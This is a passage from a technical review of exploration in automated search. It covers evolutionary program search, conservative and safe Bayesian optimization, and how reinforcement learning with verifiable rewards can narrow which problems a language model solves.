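Without the diverse start, the cloud scheduler hardly improved on the unoptimized program. The starting programs also set the scale of the grid, so removing them may have hurt partly by changing that scale. Better features helped only on the cloud problem, where several kinds of algorithm were competitive. On the transaction problem, one kind dominated, and keeping the others helped very little.

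Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, started with a baseline that always altered the best program so far. They then added the parts of OpenEvolve, an open system in the style of AlphaEvolve, one stage at a time. They compared 30 versions on three mathematical problems with four language models, using equal numbers of model outputs.

Keeping several top programs instead of one brought no significant gain. The best-ranked version altered the current best program 80% of the time and a random earlier program 20% of the time. In 91% of resampled comparisons, it beat the greedy baseline in most of the 12 settings, but the advantage was not significant after correcting for the number of versions tested. The full recipe, with a grid and islands, ranked last and beat the baseline in most settings in only 3% of comparisons.

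This is good evidence against adding all the machinery by default. It is weaker evidence against the grid, because Gupta and colleagues added the grid at the same time as they began showing the model more of the earlier programs. The runs were also short, with 160 to 1,600 outputs each, so each island received few outputs.

Gupta and colleagues got better results from a variety of search methods than from greedy runs alone. With computing time for five full runs, they started twelve runs with different methods, dropped the weakest at three checkpoints and finished one. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five greedy runs. Five different methods run to the end scored 84.54%, so most of the gain came from moving computing time to the promising runs.

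Simple sampling can compete with an archive. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Asking a language model for independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a much more elaborate system, on four problems. Showing the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, matched or beat it on six. The exact counts are uncertain because ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each problem.

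Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated one problem to allow a wider class of solutions. All three methods improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482, where lower is better. No archive could have found these better solutions under the old formulation, because they were outside the search space.

### What the variety costs

Someone has to choose the features, and a poor choice can undo the benefit. When Lehman and Stanley measured novelty by a robot's distance from the goal instead of its finishing position, success in the hard maze fell from 39 of 40 runs to 11. Robots in opposite corners counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal. Dividing the maze into a coarse grid of 16 squares made the search take about three times as long, but it still succeeded because robots in distant places counted as different.

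Code length has a similar weakness. Two versions of one algorithm can fill separate cells because one is longer, while two different algorithms of similar length compete for the same cell. A full grid may also cover less of the design space than it seems to. Vassiliades and Mouret argue that the best designs in different cells probably have much in common and lie in a small part of the space.

More features would separate more kinds of design, but the number of cells grows quickly. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. Tanveer avoids this by fixing the number of cells at 50, however many features there are. Each cell then covers a broader mix of designs, so more designs compete with each other.

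Measuring designs in weak cells leaves fewer measurements for designs similar to the best one. With 577 occupied cells, basic MAP-Elites alters the best design about once in 577 tries. If small improvements to that design are all that is needed, a greedy search will usually find a better one with the same number of measurements.

Program search wastes some effort in any case. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analyzed 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four systems. The best program was typically only four to six generations from the starting one, and most rounds went to branches that contributed nothing to it. Some of these branches are unavoidable, since nobody knows beforehand which will succeed. But about 30% of the added lines of code were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier, which suggests that the systems often repeated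 themselves.

A diverse archive can be worth having even if its best design is slightly worse, because the measured value rarely covers everything that matters. Suppose each finalist has a 50% chance of failing a later test, such as one for toxicity. Five close variants that pass or fail together have a 50% chance of all failing, while five unrelated designs that fail independently have about a 3% chance. Gaier and colleagues also cite interviews in which engineers said they used optimization tools mostly at the start of a project, to explore the options.

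## When does caution or a short budget argue against exploring?

Exploring gives up some reward now for a possible gain later. Suppose a laboratory has a known design that yields 7 per round and an untested one that yields 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 3. One test reveals which. The untested design yields 4.4 on average, so trying it lowers the expected reward in that round by 2.6. In every later round, the laboratory can use the better design, which yields 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6 on average, a gain of 0.6.

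| Rounds left | Total from the known design | Expected total if the test comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 35 | 34.8 |
| 6 | 42 | 42.4 |
| 20 | 140 | 148.8 |
| 100 | 700 | 756.8 |

If every round counts, the test is worthwhile only with at least six rounds left. If only the final design counts, even one free test beforehand helps, because it raises the expected final value from 7 to 7.6.

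A longer campaign justifies tests with a smaller chance of success. Let $p$ be the chance that the untested design is better, $B_+$ the total benefit if it is, $B_-$ the loss if it is not, and $C$ any extra cost of the test. Testing then pays when

$$p > \frac{B_- + C}{B_+ + B_-}.$$

Shu (2026), in *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems*, derives this condition for whether a program should leave the region it has been searching. In the example, with $n$ rounds left, $B_+$ is $3n$, $B_-$ is 4 and $C$ is zero, so the threshold is $4/(3n+4)$. It falls from 57% with one round left to 18% with six and 1.3% with a hundred.

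Even when only the final design counts, testing an unknown design usually takes the place of another test. With a short budget, testing a small improvement can be the better choice. If the laboratory has one test left, it could try a slight variant of the known design instead. If the variant has a 70% chance of being worth 8 and is otherwise no better than 7, the expected final value is 7.7, slightly more than the 7.6 from testing the unknown design.

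The weak point in this reasoning is the probability, which usually comes from the surrogate. If that estimate is a false low, skipping a worthwhile test can look like sound budgeting. Suppose the surrogate puts the chance of a 10 at 2% when it is really 20%. With 20 rounds left, the threshold for testing is about 6%, so the laboratory skips a test that would have gained 8.8 on average.

### One choice and no more tests

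When no tests remain, exploring can't improve a later choice, and the main danger is picking an option because its value was overestimated. Suppose a laboratory must choose between a measured molecule worth 60 and ten unmeasured ones that are all worth 50, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten predictions exceeds 60 in 82% of cases, so choosing by prediction usually loses 10. Subtracting two standard deviations from each unmeasured prediction cuts the chance of this mistake to about 1%. However, a laboratory using this rule would also usually pass over an unmeasured molecule worth 75, because its prediction would exceed the 80 it needs only 31% of the time.

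Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, build this caution into the surrogate's training. They repeatedly take measured designs and change them step by step in whatever direction raises the surrogate's prediction. The resulting designs, whose distribution they call $\mu$, are those an optimizer would find, so they are likely to include false highs. The surrogate $\hat f$ is then trained to minimize

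$$\alpha\Bigl(E_{x\sim\mu}[\hat f(x)] - E_{x\sim D}[\hat f(x)]\Bigr) + \tfrac12\,E_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\bigr],$$

where $D$ is the set of measured designs and $y$ their measured values. The last term is the ordinary prediction error. The first lowers predictions at the optimizer's designs and raises them at measured ones, with a strength set by $\alpha$. Under several assumptions, Trabucco and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the average prediction at the designs the optimizer finds is no higher than their average true value.

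One study compared methods on seven design problems, scoring each method by the best of the 128 designs it proposed. When the task was to design the body of a simulated four-legged robot, the best design in the data scored 0.565, but optimizing an ordinary surrogate produced one that scored 0.293. The conservative surrogate beat the best design in the data on every problem. Its normalized score averaged 0.985, compared with 0.750 for the ordinary surrogate and 0.852 for an average of several ordinary surrogates. On a problem with short DNA sequences, however, the ordinary surrogate scored 0.977 and the conservative one 0.945. That difference is within the variation between runs, but it is consistent with the expectation that caution helps little when the surrogate already generalizes well.

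Another approach leaves the predictions unchanged and restricts the search. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) designed glider wings using a surrogate that outputs a confidence score with its predictions. It allowed only shapes that scored at least 0.6 in the conditions the glider would meet in flight. For a short landing, dropping this requirement improved the predicted objective by 17%. But the resulting wing's upper surface crossed its lower one, and the simulator used for checking produced no answer at 92% of the relevant flight conditions. With the requirement, the median prediction error was 3.5%.

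Caution of this kind is now common in offline optimization. In *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) write that most methods build some conservative preference into the surrogate or the search. They add a preference for surrogates whose predictions change little under small changes to the network's weights. The drawback of caution, as Qian and colleagues point out, is that the data may cover the best region poorly. *Diversity By Design* (2025) adds that offline methods often sacrifice variety for high scores, and proposes a way to control that trade-off.

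### The same caution inside a loop

In the five-design loop, the initial predictions for A to E were 9, 8, 7, 4 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 4. Suppose a cautious loop ranks designs by the prediction minus one standard deviation, which gives 5, 4, 3, 0 and 1. It measures A first and gets 5. No other design scores above 4, so the loop keeps choosing A. Greedy selection settled on C, worth 7, and optimistic selection found D, worth 10.

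The penalty widens the blind spot because it applies only to unmeasured designs. A measured design keeps its full value, so even a mediocre one can outrank every unmeasured design. Trabucco and colleagues warn that if $\alpha$ is too large, the optimizer can't move away from its data.

Trabucco and colleagues' method mainly penalizes designs that the surrogate rates highly, so it need not lower D's rating further. But it also suppresses falsely high ratings, which sometimes lead a greedy loop into new regions by accident. The team did not retrain its surrogate on new measurements, so the results do not show how much this suppression would hurt a closed loop.

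Some restraint can still help a loop. In *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a generative flow network to propose DNA, RNA and protein sequences over ten rounds of 128 tests each. Without restrictions, the network often proposed sequences so unlike the data that the surrogate's ratings were unreliable. They therefore blanked out each position of a good measured sequence with a small probability $\delta$ and let the network fill the gaps. For proteins, $\delta$ was about 0.05, which changes at most about 12 of 238 positions on average.

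This restriction consistently improved the network's results. On two protein problems, most other methods found nothing better than the best starting sequence, while the restricted search found a better one in its first round. The advantage shrank as $\delta$ grew. Kim and colleagues also blank out fewer positions when the surrogate is uncertain, the opposite of an optimistic strategy, although they still score the finished sequences by an upper estimate.

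A limit like this is a *trust region*, a neighborhood of the data within which the search relies on its surrogate. Each round can begin from the best sequences found so far, so the search can still move far from its starting point if every step along the way looks good. But it is very unlikely to find a better protein that requires changes at ten particular positions if any smaller set of those changes ruins the protein. With $\delta=0.05$, the procedure would blank out all ten positions together about once in ten trillion attempts.

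The argument for staying close to the natural protein is that most distant proteins don't work, so a short campaign that explored them would waste nearly all its tests. *ProSpero* (Kmicikiewicz, Fortuin and Szczurek, 2025) compared 11 methods on eight protein problems. Only two improved on the natural protein every time, and one of them, PEX, is designed to stay near it.

The other was their own method, which limits how implausible a sequence may be instead of how far it may be from the natural protein. It changes positions that seem to matter for the protein's function, replaces each amino acid only with one from the same charge class, and uses a network trained on natural proteins to estimate how plausible the result is. It often matched or beat PEX's best score with sequences roughly two to nine times as far from the natural protein. This suggests that a loop can explore further without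 wasting its tests if something other than its own surrogate can rule out hopeless designs. On seven of the problems, though, the test results came from another trained model instead of a laboratory, and that model may also be wrong about unusual sequences.

Shu also tested confined searches, on artificial problems with only 101 candidates. Searches that stayed in their starting region reached the region containing the best candidate in about 21% of runs, compared with 94% for a search that jumped elsewhere whenever it stalled. Purely random sampling reached it in 99%, because each run could make 45 tests. These results show the disadvantage of confinement when the whole space is easy to cover, but they are weak evidence about protein design, where the space is hard to cover.

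### When one bad test is too many

So far, a bad test has wasted only one round. Suppose that in the example with 100 rounds left, a bad result also damaged equipment worth 1,000. By the formula, the untested design would then be worth testing only if it had at least a 77% chance of being better, instead of 1.3%. If the harm is unacceptable whatever the possible gain, no such calculation can justify the risk, and false highs can't be corrected by trying them because the trial itself does the damage.

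The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of strictness. Constrained search requires only the final design to be acceptable and allows violations along the way. Methods with a failure budget allow a limited number of violations. Safe search, the strictest, requires every test to be acceptable.

The best-known method for safe search is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). One application was electrical stimulation of the injured spinal cord, where a bad setting can be painful. SafeOpt needs a threshold $h$ that every tested design must reach, at least one design known to be safe, and a limit $L$ on how steeply values can change between designs. Each round has three steps.

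1. *Certify.* A Gaussian process gives each design a lower and an upper bound. If a certified design has the lower bound $\ell$, any design at distance $d$ from it must be worth at least $\ell - Ld$. SafeOpt certifies that design too if this number is at least $h$.
2. *Sort.* Among the certified designs, SafeOpt picks out those that could still be the best, and those that could extend the certified set if their value turned out to be as high as their upper bound. Sui and colleagues call the first group potential maximizers, and the second group is known as expanders.
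3. *Measure.* The laboratory tests the design in these two groups with the widest gap between its bounds.

Suppose the safety threshold is 2, values change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and measurements have no noise. Measuring a value of 5 at one design shows that every design within a distance of 3 is safe. If a design at that distance has a value of 4, the search can safely go up to 2 units further. But if the designs lie along a line and the value dips below 2 anywhere, the search can't cross the dip, however narrow it is and however good the designs on the other side are. With more variables, the search may find a way around it.

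The designs that a search can certify through such steps form its *reachable set*. Sui and colleagues prove that if the assumptions hold, SafeOpt will, with high probability, run only safe tests and identify a design within a chosen tolerance of the best reachable one after a finite number of rounds. They don't aim for the best design overall because an algorithm that knows values only to within that tolerance can't establish that anything outside the reachable set is safe.

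SafeOpt still explores within its limits. Sui and colleagues compared it with an optimistic rule restricted to certified designs, on 100 random functions with 100 safe starting points each. The optimistic rule sometimes got stuck because it did not test mediocre designs at the edge of the certified set, and so missed results that could have certified better ones. SafeOpt tests such designs to expand the certified set, and it had lower regret on average. An unrestricted optimistic rule found designs better than the best reachable one, but some of its tests fell below the threshold. On records of 351 stimulations in rats with spinal injuries, the unrestricted rule also quickly violated the threshold, while both restricted rules safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

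### How safe is safe exploration?

Later versions widened the method's use. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) allows several safety requirements separate from the value being optimized, and the 2026 review lists uses on quadrotors, drive systems and legged robots. But the guarantee depends on a limit on how complex the true function is, which users must supply before the first test. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) finds that nobody can currently derive this limit from realistic prior knowledge. If the limit is too low, the search may run unsafe tests, and if it is much too high, the bounds become so wide that the search can't certify any new tests as safe.

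In practice, most users set the bounds two or three standard deviations from the prediction. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, this often invalidates the guarantee but can still produce usefully cautious behavior. It also cites one application that reported safety violations because the Gaussian process had the wrong parameters. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that the safety of such methods can't currently be ensured in practice. It favors a version that certifies designs using only limits on steepness and noise, which engineers may find easier to judge. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the complexity limit from the data and proves that the resulting method is safe.

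Even with better bounds, a safe search can miss good options outside the set it can reach. The guarantee in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) covers only this reachable set. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes mobile networks, warns that a poor starting set combined with conservative settings can leave the search at the best point of the small region it has explored. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the safe options may form separate regions, and the search can identify only the one connected to its start. A smaller safety margin can join regions that a larger one separates, but it leaves less room for error.

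For robots that can be stopped in time, *GoSafe* (2021) can extend the search to safe regions that SafeOpt could not reach. It also tries settings outside the certified region and ends the experiment early if the robot approaches a dangerous state. If the best setting overall is among those it can reach, the method finds it to within a chosen tolerance. It may not be possible to stop a drug trial or a chemical reaction in time.

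Where early stopping is impossible, a second safe starting point can help. SafeOpt accepts any number of starting designs, so one known safe design on the far side of a dip lets it explore that region too. An older experiment, a simulation or another laboratory's records might supply that design without the dangerous tests in between. SafeOpt also keeps an explicit list of the designs it has certified as safe, so researchers know where another starting design would be useful, whereas a greedy loop doesn't show which regions it has missed.

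## Does reinforcement learning of language models show the same asymmetry?

A language model that learns from its own answers also chooses its own training data. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a training program gives the model a problem, samples several answers and checks each one automatically, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code. It then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The answers correspond to designs, and the model's probabilities correspond to a surrogate's ranking because they determine which answers get checked.

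If the model gives a wrong answer half the time, that answer appears in almost every batch, and training makes it less likely. A correct answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 rarely appears. By the formula for random audits, 16 samples have a 0.16% chance of including it, 1,000 samples have a 9.5% chance, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 samples. A run that goes through its problems 20 times, with 8 samples each time, draws only 160 samples per problem.

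GRPO, a widely used training method, gives answer $i$ the credit

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one of 16 answers is right, it gets a credit of 3.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on physics problems and found that reward raised the success rate on a problem only once the model had sampled a success on it.

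The parallel with a laboratory campaign is inexact for two reasons. Sampling is random, so an unlikely answer always has some chance of appearing, as it does under Thompson sampling. The probabilities must also add up to one, so lowering the probability of one answer raises that of others. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 90% and the right one has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If training eliminated the wrong answer and the rest grew in proportion, the right one would rise to 1 in 1,000, and 1,000 samples would then have a 63% chance of including it. In the five-design loop, by contrast, lowering the predictions for A and B did not change the prediction for D. But the same constraint means that rewarding one right answer lowers the probability of others, including right ones that the model could previously find.

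### Learned judges

Researchers in robot control had met a similar problem earlier. In an *actor-critic* method, a critic network predicts the long-run reward of each action, and an actor network learns to choose actions with high predictions. The actor therefore comes to favor actions whose reward the critic overestimates, so popular methods train two critics and use the lower prediction. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) calls the side effect *pessimistic underexploration*. If the lower prediction is highest for the wrong action, the actor concentrates its choices around that action and seldom tries the ones that would reveal the error.

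Their method keeps the lower rating for training both networks but uses an upper value to decide which actions to try. If the critics rate an action at $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, the upper value is

$$\frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2} + \beta\,\frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}.$$

Suppose both critics rate a familiar action at 8 but rate an unfamiliar one at 10 and 4. The lower ratings are 8 and 4, so the actor favors the familiar action. With $\beta=1$, the upper values are 8 and 10, which favors trying the unfamiliar action. The method also limits how far exploratory actions may stray from the actor's usual ones.

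On a simulated humanoid robot, this method scored 5,033 ± 147, while Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method at the time, scored 4,586 ± 117. The gains were smaller or absent on some other robots. When Ciosek and colleagues used the lower value instead of the upper one for exploration, performance fell on the humanoid but changed little elsewhere. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) later proposed a method with adjustable pessimism and optimism.

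Chat models are also often trained with a surrogate. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* (the surrogate) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model (the optimizer) learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. If developers retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the language model's latest answers, they correct its overestimates, because the language model now produces the overrated answers. Retraining does little for a style of answer that people would like but the reward model underrates, because the language model has learned to avoid that style, so nobody compares it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses this gap by building optimism into the training objective, and proves that the resulting exploration is sample-efficient. The proof shows that deliberate exploration can work in this setting, but experiments are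 needed to measure how much it adds to ordinary retraining.

### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

The main evidence about missed answers comes from measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, for large $k$.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 51%.

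Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual problems. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
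| 0 (the base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss was small at first and grew as training continued. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three ended slightly above the base model at 256 attempts and three slightly below. On a 30-problem contest, the base model solved 23 when given many attempts. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

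The base model could have reached some of its correct answers by luck, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. To check, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is much harder. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) responds with a stricter measure, which counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and argues that training promotes correct reasoning.

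The total number of problems solved can also fall while a model starts solving new ones. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) found that models started solving some problems and stopped solving a larger number. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems were no longer solved. Chance explains part of the change in both directions, because a model with a 1 in 1,000 success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

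Chen and colleagues argue that most training effort goes to problems where training can't raise pass@256. If a model solves a problem in one of every eight attempts, it will almost certainly succeed within 256, so more training on that problem can only concentrate its probability on fewer answers. Between the 5th and 20th epochs, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

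Newer results depend heavily on the task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics, or on mathematics with some programming, and gave each version 1,024 attempts per problem.

| Benchmark | Base, 1 attempt | Mathematics training, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | Mathematics training, 1,024 attempts | Mixed training, 1,024 attempts |
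|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| BoxNet (reasoning puzzles) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so after mathematics training the model solved two fewer problems in one year's contest and two more in the other's. The change on BoxNet is much larger. Cheng and colleagues suggest that many-attempt gains generally appear where the base model seldom succeeds. They also compared the solution methods in 16 answers per problem from each model. The trained model used fewer methods (2.7 on average, down from 3.2), but 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from the base model's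 16. Those methods may not be new, since a method that the base model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of being absent from a sample of 16.

The clearest counterexample is *AuXSpec* (2026), in which a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. The trained model solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The gap was narrowing as attempts increased, so more attempts might close part of it. The starting model was already fairly successful, so low initial success can't be the only condition for a gain.

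Studies of where the gains come from mostly find that training helps models make better use of abilities they already have. Yang compared 20 published models with their starting models, all of which could already reason at length. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or answering correctly more often. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had seemed to solve, 3.5% held up under further sampling and reading. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts. It adds that longer training can bring modest improvements in reasoning itself.

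Success within a large number of attempts is an imperfect measure of ability. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that it gives credit for lucky guesses when there are few possible answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options, for instance, random guessing would solve almost every problem within 1,024 attempts.

### Why a gain can cost other problems

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models the loss mathematically. A model has several solution strategies, uses strategy $j$ with probability $w_j$, and solves problem $x$ with it with probability $q_{xj}$. Its success rate on the problem is $\sum_j w_j q_{xj}$. If $f_j$ is the average success rate of strategy $j$ over all problems, idealized training for a time $\tau$ changes the initial probabilities $w_{0,j}$ to

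$$w_j \;\propto\; w_{0,j}\,e^{\tau f_j}.$$

Suppose strategy A solves 70% of the problems and strategy B solves only the other 30%. A model that uses each half the time has a pass@1 of 50%. If training raises A's share to 99.9%, pass@1 rises to about 70%, but the success rate on B's problems falls from 50% to 0.1%. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solves only 23% of B's problems.

Liu proves that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on at least one problem. The loss comes from sharing strategies across problems, so if each problem had its own model, idealized training would never reduce success on any of them. A strategy that works on almost every problem can also avoid the loss.

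The theorem assumes that each strategy's success rates stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a model that gets better at a strategy or learns a new one. It explains how training can narrow a model's abilities, but it doesn't prove that real training must do so.

### Entropy collapse

As training makes successful answers more likely, a model's samples usually become more alike. Researchers track this with *entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words or word pieces:

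$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Two equally likely options give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. *Entropy collapse* is a fall in entropy so large that the model almost stops trying alternatives. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps. By then, the agent had stopped exploring.

The collapse can reinforce itself. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a cycle in which low entropy leads to identical rewards, which give GRPO no training signal. With eight samples and a 50% success rate, all eight get the same reward less than 1% of the time. With a 1% success rate, this happens 92% of the time, almost always because all eight are wrong. In that study, correct solutions had become rarer in the samples but had not disappeared.

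Low entropy doesn't fully explain why trained models solve fewer problems than their base models when given many attempts. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling more random, so that its entropy matched the base model's, it solved slightly more problems within many attempts but still fewer than the base model. Entropy can also be a misleading measure of variety. Wu and colleagues found trained models whose individual word choices had become less certain on average while their final answers had become more uniform.

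### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to keep entropy from falling. *PAEC* (2026) reviews several ways to do this, including adding an entropy bonus to the reward. Another method, Clip-Higher, relaxes the limit on how much one update may raise a word's probability, so rare words can become more likely faster. *STARE* (2026) adjusts the credit for the words that affect entropy most, to bring entropy to a target level. It beat competing methods by 4–8% on two mathematics contests, although a higher contest score doesn't by itself show that the model can solve a wider range of problems.

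More entropy is not always better. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that models should concentrate on one approach for easy problems and keep alternatives for problems they can barely solve. *Long-MDR* (2026) intervenes only when entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped rising. It then restores a model saved before the collapse and resumes training with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

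Researchers have also changed the reward to favor variety. One approach rewards a batch of $k$ answers if at least one succeeds. A small increase in the success rate $p$ then raises the expected reward by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times that increase. With batches of eight, the same increase raises the expected reward about 120 times as much at a success rate of 1% as at 50%. This directs training toward hard problems, but a batch with no success still gets no reward. In Liu's model, a diversity bonus can improve both pass@1 and pass@k only if the original training traded one for the other inefficiently.

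Chen and colleagues instead changed which problems the model learns from. With eight samples per problem, their method gives a weight of about 6 to problems with no successes, 2 to problems with one and 0.7 to problems with two, and gives no weight to those with four or more. Because the method doesn't use GRPO's formula, the model can still learn from a batch in which every answer is wrong, by making those answers less likely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method.

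| Training | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 53.3% | 64.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 10.8% | 46.7% | 77.5% | 93.0% |
| Weighted toward unsolved problems | 9.9% | 63.3% | 75.6% | 96.6% |

The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to only three problems. On two larger benchmarks, the new method roughly matched the base model at 256 attempts, while a standard method fell 8.5 and 9.8 points below it. The new method also gave less weight to rewards for right answers. That change alone kept the AIME result at 53.3%, so the choice of problems probably accounts for the rest of the gain. The new method's pass@1 was slightly lower than GRPO's.

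Varied tasks can also help, but not reliably. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to 48,000 mathematics problems, the BoxNet result rose from 51% to 67%, but the CodeContests result fell, even though CodeContests is a programming benchmark.

Harder tasks help only if the model sometimes succeeds at them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of tasks can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested problems that chain several calculations together. After seeing examples that chained two calculations, a model learned through reinforcement to solve problems that chained three to five. A model that could do each calculation but had seen no chained examples did not improve. Earlier work, however, had found that reinforcement can teach models to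 combine skills they already have.

Hints are another way to produce a first success. Yang tried five ways of giving a model the physical setup of problems it almost never solved. The hints changed the model's behavior during training but didn't clearly improve its results on new problems compared with ordinary training.

A model can also learn from answers it did not generate. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, and it solved more problems than its base model however many attempts the two were given. The stronger model had supplied solutions that the weaker one might almost never have sampled.
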